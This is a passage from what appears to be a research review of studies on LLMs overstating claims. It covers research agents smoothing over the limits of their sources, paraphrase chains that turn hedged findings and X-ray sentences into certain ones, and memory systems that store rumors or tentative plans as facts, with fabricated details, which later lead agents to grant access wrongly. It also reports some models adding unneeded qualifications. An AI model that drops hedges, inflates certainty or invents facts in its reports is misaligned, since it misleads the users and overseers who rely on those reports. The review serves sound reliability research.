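The closest large test, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), examines research agents, which search for sources and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one model-based agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and contradictions. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), with 3 or more meaning materially overstated.

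All seven systems overstated some conclusions. Across four sets of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was about 23 to 32% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, 45 to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude's 2025 advantage does not appear here, but the tests differ too much to show that the models' ranking changed. The scores are also debatable, because a human annotator who checked a sample gave at least a 3 to 62% of the conclusions that the scoring model had rated 3 or more.

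Some of the overstatement arose before any summarizing. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, so they may never have seen the limits they left out. When the researchers gave the models the full documents, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. Adding instructions about calibration lowered the shares to 12% for Luna and 25% for Sonnet 5. The 51% is more worrying for agents' notes, because Sonnet 5 overstated about half its conclusions even with the full text in its context. The effect of the instructions suggests that the earlier backfire was specific to that prompt or those models.

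Other recent results are harder to compare. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found that people rated human summaries as more faithful than those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but did not measure scope separately. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 model-written statements of papers' contributions and judged 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. Many generics would count as supported under a loose enough standard, so the two findings needn't conflict.

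Models can also be too cautious. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened 38% of the claims or limited them to the tested settings, and retracted another 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. When asked only to polish the text, no model added more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained, even over three rounds for the models tested that way.

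The request can therefore change both p and q, even for the same model. But the extra caution was often of little use. Two doctoral students with access to the full papers examined 60 of the qualifications added by GPT-6 Astra and two other models. They agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information and that 16 were warranted. These models could lengthen the paragraphs they revised, whereas an agent compressing its notes has less room to add anything.

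### How an agent's own notes differ

The reader of an agent's notes is usually the same model or a similar one. If it interprets generic statements as broadly as ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek did, a note missing its scope condition could mislead it more than a person. But those models were judging published findings on familiar subjects. An agent reading about timeouts in a private web service has no scientific literature on them to draw on, and may be more likely to check.

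Abstracts are short, so the models didn't have to cut much, yet they still broadened the conclusions. An agent that compacts a long session, by contrast, has to leave out most of it. This puts scope conditions at greater risk, and agents do lose them from the lessons they write after tasks. However, the scientists had stated the limits explicitly in their abstracts. An agent may never have recorded that it tried something only on the test server, in which case the limit was already missing before the summary was written.

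A note also differs from a summary in that it is meant to help with the next action. This gives the agent a reason to keep "not tested", which marks work still to be done, but also a reason to turn findings into instructions. "Enlarging the pool stopped the timeouts on the test server on Tuesday" could become "enlarge the pool", which leaves out the server, the date and the result that justified the advice. In the 2025 study, such recommendations were the rarest of the three changes in the older models' summaries, but those models' task was to summarize research, not plan work.

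Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that the most important thing about a summary is whether readers can recover the context it leaves out. Anyone who doubts the summary of the dulaglutide trial can open the abstract and find the 26 weeks, but the log that an agent's note was based on may already be gone.

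## Experiments on expressed certainty after one rewrite and after five

*From 'May' to 'Is'*, a 2026 study by Belem, Wu and colleagues, measures how certain a claim sounds rather than how broad it is. The researchers had language models reword single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports, then checked whether each new version sounded more certain than the original. They also had models reword their own output up to five times in a row.

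Earlier studies used similar chains but, like *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did not score certainty. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tracked facts and word overlap through 100 rounds of translation or rephrasing, and *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) tracked facts that agents relay to one another.

### How the study measures certainty

The judge is another language model, gpt-5.4-mini. It sees the original and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which, and reasons about the wording of each. It picks one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B. The researchers then ask again with the texts in reverse order. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, they keep the weaker one. If the answers favour different texts, they count the pair as a tie. This happened for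 7 to 18% of the science rewrites, depending on the model and task. "Certainty distortion" is the share of rewrites that sound more or less certain than the original.

The researchers compare pairs of sentences because classifiers that score one sentence at a time missed many increases in certainty. One classifier gave a certainty score of 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to a version saying that the findings "strongly support" it.

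To test the judge, the researchers made sets of sentence pairs with known differences and ran it on 100 pairs from each set. An early version that could give only three answers correctly identified 99 of the 100 decreases in certainty and 91 of the 100 increases. But among 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it labelled nine as increases and four as decreases. If the final judge makes similar mistakes, some of the measured distortion is noise, with more false increases than false decreases. However, some of the pairs written to be equally certain may not have been, since models wrote them and the three researchers who labelled a sample agreed much less about these pairs than about the others.

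The final judge also had to match human readers. The researchers kept the answers of 129 people, each of whom compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240. These annotators agreed little with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (alpha has the same reference points as Cohen's kappa). The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical annotator's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more annotator, but many individual pairs may have no agreed answer. The human check used only scientific findings, so nobody has compared the judge with people on X-ray sentences.

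### Results after one rewrite

The science set contained 397 findings, which the models paraphrased or rewrote as a *New York Times* journalist would. The medical set contained 800 sentences from X-ray reports, which the models paraphrased or put into plain language. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed in certainty. The last two columns show how many rewrites sounded surer for each one that sounded less sure.

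| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Average | Surer per less sure, science | Surer per less sure, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
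| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it. On science, however, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 inflated and reduced it about equally often. On X-ray sentences, gpt-5.4-nano leaned most strongly toward inflation, while Llama more often made sentences less certain.

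Llama's X-ray result may depend on the judge. When the researchers scored the same paraphrases with an older classifier, Llama inflated certainty in 11.8% of them and weakened it in only 1.2%. That classifier was trained on scientific findings and is poor at detecting increases, so its result is inconclusive. Under both judges, inflation was more common than deflation for most models, although the classifier's distortion rates were lower throughout.

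Most of the changes were slight. If only rewrites judged "clearly" more or less certain are counted, the distortion rate in the news task falls from 44–75% to 4–16%, though four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. If the judge wrongly flags a change in 13% of unchanged pairs and catches nearly every real change, the true averages would be about 20–42%, rather than the measured 30–49%.

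Tentative sentences matter most for an agent's notes. The researchers ranked the original sentences by certainty and compared the bottom and top quarters. On science sentences, every model except gpt-5.4-nano made 50 to 75% of the least certain ones sound surer and 20 to 50% of the most certain ones sound less sure. On X-ray sentences, most models made 25 to 30% of the least certain ones sound surer and under 16% of the most certain ones sound less sure. Very certain sentences have little room to sound surer, and very tentative ones have little room to sound less sure, but these limits should roughly cancel out between two groups of equal size. The difference therefore suggests that the models have a real tendency to add certainty.

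In one example, a finding stated that professional culture and peer influence "appears to be" significant in decisions about antibiotics. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the hedge and added "heavily", writing that the decision "is heavily influenced by" professional norms and colleagues' opinions.

The instructions may have encouraged such changes. The prompt for paraphrasing science included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, so a model that followed it closely would have had to reword "appears to be". An agent that consolidates its notes can preserve the hedge by copying a good line unchanged. But the prompts for news and X-ray paraphrases had no such instruction, and news rewriting caused the most distortion.

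### Larger models

The researchers ran these experiments between March and May 2026, so the experiments do not cover the newest models. The researchers did test larger versions from three of the families on two tasks. In the table, the percentage of less certain rewrites is the total minus the percentage of more certain rewrites.

| Model | News, surer | News, less sure | X-ray paraphrase, surer | X-ray paraphrase, less sure |
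|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger Claude models overstated certainty in fewer news rewrites, but size made no consistent difference on X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it when rewriting news, but raised it almost six times as often as it lowered it on X-ray sentences. A model's tendency can thus reverse between tasks, so its results on news or X-ray reports may not predict how it writes notes about a coding problem.

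The judge belongs to the same family as the GPT models, so it might be biased towards their style. However, the older classifier also detected more deflation than inflation in gpt-5.4-mini's news rewrites.

### Whole documents and human writers

Agents usually rewrite passages rather than single sentences, so the researchers had the five original models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts and summarize each in one sentence. The models also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched each claim or sentence with its counterpart, then compared their certainty.

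In the abstracts, 15 to 25% of matched claims changed, and inflation was 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as deflation. The highest ratio came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 21% of claims sound more certain. In the X-ray reports, only 2 to 5% of sentences changed, with ratios between 0.9 and 4.6. Most sentences in such reports are plain descriptions, so there is little hedging to remove.

The one-sentence summaries are the study's closest equivalent to compaction, but the published rates combine them with the paraphrases. The judge also doesn't score claims that have no counterpart in the rewrite, so a weak guess that a summary leaves out doesn't count as a change in certainty. The researchers call these results initial evidence because they haven't checked this version of the judge against human judgments.

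Human writers also change certainty. The science set pairs each finding with a sentence from a real news story, and the same judge found a change in 23.9% of these pairs, compared with 44 to 75% of the models' news rewrites. The comparison is not controlled, because journalists had the rest of the paper, other sources and an editor's requirements to consider.

The researchers used only pairs that annotators had rated as closely matched in content, which may also favour the humans. If annotators gave lower ratings to news sentences that exaggerated a finding, this selection would have removed some of the worst human distortions.

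### Five rewrites in a row

In the chain experiment, each model paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased its own paraphrase, and so on for up to five rounds. The judge compared every version with the original sentence.

On science, both inflation and deflation rose sharply at the first rewrite and then levelled off. On X-ray sentences, inflation kept growing, by 13 to 20 percentage points across the models between the first rewrite and the fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had inflated 20% of the sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. Deflation stayed nearly flat, below 15% for every model except Llama.

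A hedge can be lost over several steps, and the two-state model leaves out these partial losses. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". In another, an opacity that "could represent" early pneumonia became an infiltrate "suggested by" the image, and then one "evidenced by" it.

#### Comparison with a constant loss

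A constant loss of 20% per rewrite, as in the two-state example, would leave 67% of the sentences inflated after five rewrites, but the observed figure was 40%. The 20% is a share of all the sentences, and many have no hedge to lose, since the researchers chose half of the sentences because a classifier had labelled them certain. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the loss slows down.

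Suppose only half the sentences expressed any doubt, and all the inflation happened in that half. The first rewrite would then have inflated 40% of the doubtful sentences. If each later rewrite inflated the same share of those that remained, 92% of the doubtful sentences would be inflated after five rewrites, or 46% of all sentences. The observed figure, 40% of all sentences, is close to this, so each rewrite could have inflated a nearly constant share of the sentences that still expressed doubt.

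That calculation is also rough, because models sometimes strengthened sentences that had no hedge, and the judge's false alarms would appear in every round without accumulating. To estimate a loss rate properly, the researchers would have to follow only the hedged sentences and record when each hedge weakened or disappeared.

#### Whether doubt comes back

For two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-5.4-nano, the researchers plotted the judge's verdict on each sentence at every round. In the X-ray chains, sentences that had become surer than the original rarely went back, while sentences that had become less certain were more likely to end up surer. This is some evidence that once a rewrite removes doubt, later rewrites seldom restore it, although the researchers give no counts.

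The levelling off probably happened because the sentences that were easiest to change did so in the first rewrite. After that, each model was paraphrasing text it had already put in its own style. Hedges probably weren't returning as fast as others disappeared, because on science, too, sentences rarely switched back and forth between more and less certain. The distribution of the judge's scores still moved toward greater certainty between the first and fifth rewrites, so some claims may have grown stronger after they had already counted as inflated.

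The researchers suggest that X-ray sentences kept changing because they contain more hedges to weaken. They counted 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words, against 1.54 in the science set. But science sentences average 29 words and X-ray sentences about 11, so both sets have roughly one marker for every two sentences. The density of hedges may therefore explain less than it seems to.

The X-ray results are probably the better guide to an agent's notes, because the model can't have learned about one patient's lungs or one private service's connection pool in training. "This could represent" a collapsed part of the lung is also the same kind of guess as "the timeouts may come from the connection pool". If notes behave like the X-ray sentences, the first rewrite would do less damage than it does to science claims, but later ones would add more.

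From the second rewrite onward, an agent may have only its earlier note to work from, much like the models in these chains. Unlike those models, which had to change the text every time, an agent can leave an old note unchanged.

### Possible causes

#### Shortening

Shorter rewrites were more likely to be inflated, but news rewriting still increased inflation after the researchers adjusted for length, closeness of meaning and the model used. In the news task, several models still inflated about 45 to 55% of the rewrites whose length was within one word of the original's.

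Shortening is therefore part of the explanation, but not all of it. It could matter more in compaction than in these sentence-by-sentence rewrites.

#### Prior belief

A model might remove the hedge from a claim it already believes. To test this, the researchers asked models about each science claim, combined the models' stance and confidence into one score, and compared that score with the change in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which they do not consider meaningful.

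This counts slightly against the worry that an agent drops a hedge because it has come to favour its own guess. But the experiment tested only agreement with a published finding, which is different from spending an hour on a diagnosis and planning the next steps around it.

#### Habits of genre

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often began their news rewrites with phrases like "Researchers have discovered". One source said that studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can be used to produce regeneration in certain wounds. Claude's rewrite presented this as a discovery by scientists, while gpt-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence that". Compared with paraphrasing, the news task raised distortion by 26.7 percentage points for Claude and 15.1 for Gemini, but by 5 to 7 for gpt-5.4-nano and Llama.

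Genre can't explain why plain paraphrases also changed. It could still affect agents, since a file of project notes resembles technical documentation, which mostly states how things work. A format closer to a lab notebook or a bug report, where writers often record what they have not yet tried, might lead agents to write differently. The study did not test either kind of text.

#### Preference training

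Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models penalize expressed doubt by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

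A model trained on such scores could learn to sound certain. But the scored texts were answers to questions, where a hedge expressed the answerer's own doubt. In a paraphrase, the doubt is the source's, and a good reward model might penalize removing it as an error. An agent recording its own guess resembles both cases, because the doubt is its own but its task is to report accurately what it found.

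Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect preference training, and note that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models tested. This is weak evidence because it concerns one model, and the preview label doesn't show how much preference training that model had received. A better test would compare the same model before and after such training on the same rewriting task. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in this way, but didn't measure certainty.

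### Disagreement about temperature

The main experiments used a temperature of 1. The researchers then repeated the science tasks with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Distortion rose by 9 to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes were toward greater certainty.

This conflicts with earlier advice. Peters and Chin-Yee found that their models generalized less at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommended 0 for high-stakes summaries. Only 400 of their 4,900 summaries used a temperature of 0.

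The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. One measured how broadly a summary stated a result, and the other how sure a reworded sentence sounded. These can change in opposite directions, as they did in the summary of the coffee trial. The studies also used different models, and the higher temperature tested was 0.7 in one study and 1 in the other.

In the theory of iterated learning, always choosing the likelier option magnifies a slight preference, which could also explain both results. At a low temperature, a model that usually keeps the past tense of a result would keep it more often and so overgeneralize less. The same model would also drop a particular "may" more often if it usually drops it. Neither study tested this explanation.

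A low temperature can preserve facts without preserving hedges. Mohamed and colleagues found that a small Llama model translating 30 news articles back and forth between English and French lost few facts at a temperature near 0 but most facts at 1. A developer who lowers the temperature to keep file names and error codes correct could therefore make the model drop "not tested" more consistently.

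Developers can check this for their own agents by having the model write the same note many times at its usual temperature. Lowering the temperature will probably help preserve "not tested" if most copies include it, but will probably cause it to be omitted even more often if most copies leave it out.

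## Experiments on memory systems given doubtful or second-hand claims

The paraphrasing experiments tested only how models reword a claim. A memory system also chooses which claims to keep, and an agent later uses them to make decisions. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tested both how memories are written and how agents read them, using one false claim, that an employee called Alice has administrator ("admin") access to a company's systems.

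### What memory software writes

Kwon gave five wordings of the claim, including "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday," to mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to turn conversations into short standalone facts. Both products stored all five as plain facts, sometimes with a date, as in "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". A third store saved each message word for word with a speaker label, so the claim was still recorded as something a user had said.

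None of the five remarks contains a hedge, although Kwon describes this as software turning hedged remarks into confident facts. The remarks are casual and don't explain how the speaker knows, but they state the promotion outright. mem0 and LangMem removed the attribution. The scoring also looked for attribution. It counted an entry as a flat fact if it contained no word such as "said", "according" or "user:", so entries in the word-for-word store, which puts "user:" before every message, could not be counted this way. Kwon also tried four models inside mem0 and found that at least four of every five entries had no uncertainty marker, but a faithful copy of these remarks wouldn't have had one either.

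Kwon did give real hedges to Zep, a hosted service that stores facts as links in a graph. In tests with 12 invented people, Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a flat fact, though it is unclear whether it kept the hedge or left out the claim entirely. It dropped "rumor has it" for 11 of the 12 people, leaving entries such as "X was promoted to admin", and dropped plain attributions in all 12 cases. Since "rumor has it" is partly a hedge and partly a vague attribution, Zep may have dropped it for the same reason it dropped the other attributions.

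Zep keeps the original message beside the unhedged fact, so the doubt is still stored, but a search won't necessarily rank the original message higher. Many memory systems search by comparing numerical representations of what sentences mean. In the representation that Kwon used with mem0, "Alice is probably an admin" was about as close to "Alice is an admin" as an unhedged paraphrase was.

Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gave mem0 ten second-hand claims that contained hedges or signs of hearsay. mem0 wrote entries for eight of them, and a word-list checker flagged five of the eight for losing such markers (95% interval 31 to 86%). One source read "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". The entry stated that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which presented the rumor as fact and added a date that nobody had mentioned. The rate is only a rough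 guide, because the checker also wrongly flagged one of five entries from confident sources, and the remark behind Kwon's clearest example produced no entry in another run.

### Tentative plans and passing remarks

A rumor is both uncertain and second-hand, so it can be hard to tell which of these details the software lost. A user's own plans separate the two, because the user is the source whether the plan is tentative or settled. In *AgentMemGate*, Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari (2026) used a model to write conversations in which a user considers a change, such as moving to another city or switching to another shop. In later sessions, the user confirms the plan, abandons it or leaves it undecided. They ran mem0 and Graphiti, Zep's graph software, on these conversations and asked after each session what was currently true of the user. While the outcome was still unknown, mem0 presented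 35.2% of the plans as current facts, and Graphiti 27.3%.

mem0 nevertheless answered 79% of the final questions correctly, partly because users who carried out a plan usually said so, which made the premature entry true. A test that looks only at the end of a conversation would therefore miss many of these errors, although an agent could have acted on them in the meantime.

Sharma and colleagues also built a simpler memory system to compare two extraction prompts, both run on GPT-5.5. A prompt that recorded values literally stored 87.5% of 40 plans that had not come true as current facts, however strongly the user had hedged. A prompt that recorded plans as plans stored 2.5% of them as current facts. The system had one field for each attribute, such as the user's grocery shop, and the field could hold a name but not how certain it was. The second prompt mostly avoided the error by creating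 a separate item, such as a "grocery plan", that matched no field and so left the current shop unchanged. It worked less well on plans that sounded settled, such as those with a date.

By the end of the conversations, the literal prompt's error rate had fallen from 87.5% to 47.5%, because some users mentioned that they had abandoned their plans. Plans that nobody mentioned again stayed in the store as facts. A guess that the connection pool caused the timeouts could also be stored as a fact if an agent kept its notes as a form with a line for "cause of the timeouts". The agent would have to fill in the line or leave it blank, and if no later session tested the pool, nothing would correct the entry.

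Notes can also drop the limits on when a claim applies. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote notes on chats in which the user made one passing remark, and they recorded it as a lasting trait in 78 to 100% of cases. The effect on later answers was much smaller. Only DeepSeek clearly left out more of the information the user needed when it had these notes than when it had notes on the same chats without the remark. Some of the apparent harm came from having any earlier chat in memory, whatever the notes claimed about the user.

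### How the wording changes decisions

To test reading separately from writing, Kwon put notes about Alice directly into an agent's prompt. The agent handles requests to use company resources, each of which requires one of four clearance levels: viewer, editor, admin or owner. It can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it cannot reliably determine Alice's clearance. Alice is really a viewer, but every note gives her clearance as admin, with varying degrees of confidence. The table shows the rate of wrongful grants.

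| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, with "a user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "reportedly" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| "probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
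| "recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The mix of requests in the test caps the rate at 0.81. A model that takes the note as true grants requests that need editor or admin clearance and refuses those that need owner clearance, so its rate depends only on how many of each the test contains. When Kwon used each level equally often and counted only requests above Alice's real clearance, the same behaviour gave 0.67, because an admin may use two of the three levels above viewer. The identical figures in the first row therefore show that all five models believed the note completely, but they are not an estimate of how often agents make such mistakes in practice.

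"Probably" reduced wrongful grants in every model. Kwon also tested "may" and "might" and reports an average for the three words. For GPT-4o mini and Qwen, the average is 0.13, a third of their rate for "probably" alone, so "may" and "might" must have led to almost no wrongful grants. If agents read technical notes in the same way, even these weaker models would be less likely to act on "the timeouts may come from the connection pool", as long as the note kept "may".

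"Reportedly" had almost no effect, and the models' explanations suggest two reasons. In 18 of its 19 wrongful grants, Sonnet granted the request even though its explanation described the evidence as weak. GPT-4o mini's and Llama's explanations never mentioned the weak evidence and treated Alice as an admin. Kwon identified these cases by searching for keywords, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the decision. Other hearsay phrases had inconsistent effects. "I heard" stopped Sonnet from granting anything but made no difference to Llama.

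#### Attribution without a hedge

Adding "a user states" made a clear difference only for Haiku, and falsely claiming that the information came from the "system of record" worked as well as a flat assertion. Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confidently a claim is stated, not to its source.

One result doesn't fit that conclusion. When agents read the original remark from the word-for-word store, Sonnet escalated and granted nothing improperly, while the other four models granted as much as before. The remark contains no hedge, although Kwon attributes Sonnet's caution to one. Perhaps Sonnet treated the claim as unsupported when it appeared in a chat message, but not when a tidy note attributed it to a user. Keeping the raw record may therefore help some models for reasons unrelated to hedges, but it did not help most of those tested.

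#### A second task and stronger models

Kwon repeated the test with an agent that approves expenses, giving it a note that overstated the remaining budget. Flat, attributed and falsely authoritative notes all led to wrongful approvals at a rate of 0.38, the ceiling for that test. Hedges worked less well than before. "Probably around" brought Haiku down to 0.05 but left Sonnet at 0.33 and had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. Only a statement that nobody had ever reconciled the figure worked on all five models. The models may have taken "probably around" to mean that the figure was rounded. "Never reconciled", like "I have not tested this", describes a check that nobody made, which may be why it was harder to ignore.

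Hedges had more effect on stronger models. In the access task, GPT-5.4 granted nothing improperly when the note contained "probably", "may" or "might", or stated that the claim was unverified, and it averaged only 0.05 for hearsay. GPT-5.4 mini did almost as well on the other hedges but averaged 0.41 for hearsay. A small open model with 30 billion parameters granted requests at the full rate whatever the hedge.

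If this trend continues, losing a hedge will matter more for the best agents than for weak ones, which often ignore it anyway.

### Wrongful denials and outdated facts

To rule out a general tendency to grant requests, Kwon reversed the task by making Alice a real admin whose note described her as only a viewer. Given the flat note, all three models tested denied every legitimate request. When the note said "probably only a viewer", Sonnet and Llama escalated the requests instead of denying them, while GPT-4o mini still denied them all. Flat notes therefore led models to deny requests wrongly as well as grant them wrongly. The hedged notes created extra work, because someone else had to handle each escalated request even though Alice was entitled to make it.

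A note can also cause harm without overstating anything. Kwon wrote sessions in which someone mentions Alice's promotion early on, then the conversation moves to other subjects. Later she loses the promotion. When the session included the correction, mem0 and LangMem both updated their entries, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the session, both products kept the promotion as a fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

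Neither product could have known about the change, so this is not certainty inflation, but it shows why a date is part of a claim's epistemic status. Kwon writes that the stored fact had no trace of its age. However, mem0's example included an approximate date, which could have given a careful reader a reason to check. LangMem's version placed the promotion "last week", which becomes false as the entry ages. A coding agent's note that "the tests pass now" would have the same problem after the next change to the code.

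### How often lost doubt is the problem

Kwon wrote the claims used in the access tests, so those tests can't show how often memory systems drop hedges in ordinary use. *FACTWASH* includes a corpus closer to ordinary use, built from the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. Kwon chose threads that contained quoted or forwarded messages and had a model extract memories from them with a generic prompt. Kwon then read 101 of the resulting entries alongside their sources and marked those that would mislead a later reader.

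Of the 94 usable entries, 29 were misleading. Only two of these had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a scope condition. The other 27 contained claims that the model had invented or wrongly inferred. One entry read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but its source was an email asking Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report.

An earlier set of entries, from conversations Kwon had written to contain hearsay, gave a different result. Of the 20 misleading entries, 11 (55%) had lost some part of the claim's epistemic status. Both the 55% and the 7% are shares of the misleading entries, but *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) repeats them as shares of all entries, which would make the problem look much more common than the corpus suggests.

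For the emails, the share of all entries was about 2% (two of 94). Even this may be too high, because the word-list checker, which looks for these losses, had flagged roughly half of the labelled entries. Kwon judged about two thirds of the flagged entries harmless. Business emails contain many phrases like "I think" that a summary can drop without misleading anyone.

These counts depend on one person's judgment. When Kwon relabelled 40 of the entries without seeing the first labels, only 28 got the same label, and Kwon was stricter the second time. Kwon also chose and labelled the entries differently in the two sets. The counts differ enough between the sets to suggest that the type of conversation matters, but they don't give reliable rates for either type.

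Researchers have also studied invented claims separately. The benchmark *HaluMem* (2025), for example, tests for fabricated or incorrect memories at each stage, from extraction to answering questions. A developer whose agent mostly reads business email would probably do better to start with these errors than with lost hedges. The priority is less clear for debugging sessions, which contain many guesses, like the hearsay conversations, but also test results and error messages that need no hedge.

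### Claims that lack the user's authority

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested lost attribution on a larger scale with a benchmark called AuthMem-Bench. They added seven kinds of claim to each of 50 customer service conversations with airlines, shops and phone companies. Each claim appears in two versions of the conversation, making 350 matched pairs. In one version, the user states the claim directly. In the other, the claim comes from a source that cannot speak for the user, and the user never adopts it.

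In one pair of conversations, for example, the user mentions living in Asterhaven, an invented city, in the first, while in the second a tool returns a third-party report that the user lives there. If the memory stored from the second is "The user's home city is Asterhaven", it presents the claim with more authority than its source had.

Authority here means permission to act on a claim, which is separate from how likely the claim is to be true. The report about Asterhaven may be correct, but an agent shouldn't change the user's profile because of it. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether memory systems keep attributions, and its results can't be used to estimate how often hedges are lost.

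Zhan and colleagues tested seven memory-writing prompts with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They adapted five of the prompts from the instructions of existing products and wrote the other two themselves, but they didn't run the products. On average, the models left out 74% of the unauthorized claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority and stored 8.2% with their proper status. About two thirds of the stored claims therefore had too much authority.

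| Prompt | Stored with too much authority | Stored with proper status | Omitted | Upgraded, as a share of those stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 classic | 7.6% | 0.4% | 92.0% | 95% |
| LangMem | 16.0% | 17.9% | 66.1% | 47% |
| Mem0-inspired (the researchers' own) | 16.4% | 0.7% | 82.9% | 96% |
| Mem0 additive | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Minimal (the researchers' own) | 21.6% | 3.7% | 74.7% | 85% |
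| Letta | 22.0% | 8.2% | 69.8% | 73% |
| Graphiti | 24.0% | 9.3% | 66.8% | 72% |

The first column is misleading on its own because Mem0 classic has the lowest rate of upgrades only through omission. Its prompt calls for personal information about the user, so the models left out most of the other claims. When they did store one, they nearly always dropped the source. With the LangMem prompt, which calls for caveats on reported or uncertain information, the models upgraded about half of what they stored. With the Mem0-inspired prompt, which forbids notes on where information came from, they upgraded almost everything.

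The share of claims upgraded also varied by model. GPT-5.5 upgraded 5.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.4%, but GPT-5.5 stored only 11.2% of the claims at all.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided whether each entry had gained authority. Zhan and colleagues had a second model check 8,686 of its decisions, a sample with many difficult cases, and the two agreed on 85%. A third model settled the disagreements where it could. Using the majority decisions changed the average upgrade rate only from 17.8% to 18.0%.

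#### Requiring the model to keep the claim

To see how the model would record the claims it had been omitting, the researchers marked the claim in each conversation and told the model to store it. This raised the share of unauthorized claims stored from 25.3% with the Minimal prompt alone to 83.5%, and the share upgraded from 21.6% to 55.8%.

With the instruction, the share of stored claims that the models upgraded fell from 85% to 67%. The total upgraded still rose because the models had to store many claims that they would otherwise have left out, and they dropped the source from most of them. GPT-5.4 mini changed the most. It upgraded only 8.3% of all claims under the ordinary prompt, because it stored very little, and 54.6% with the instruction.

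The forced version is probably the better comparison for an agent's working notes. A customer service system can ignore a remark about someone's home city, but a coding agent that has spent a session investigating the connection pool can hardly leave that out of its notes, because it will need the information in the next session.

#### Acting on the stored claims

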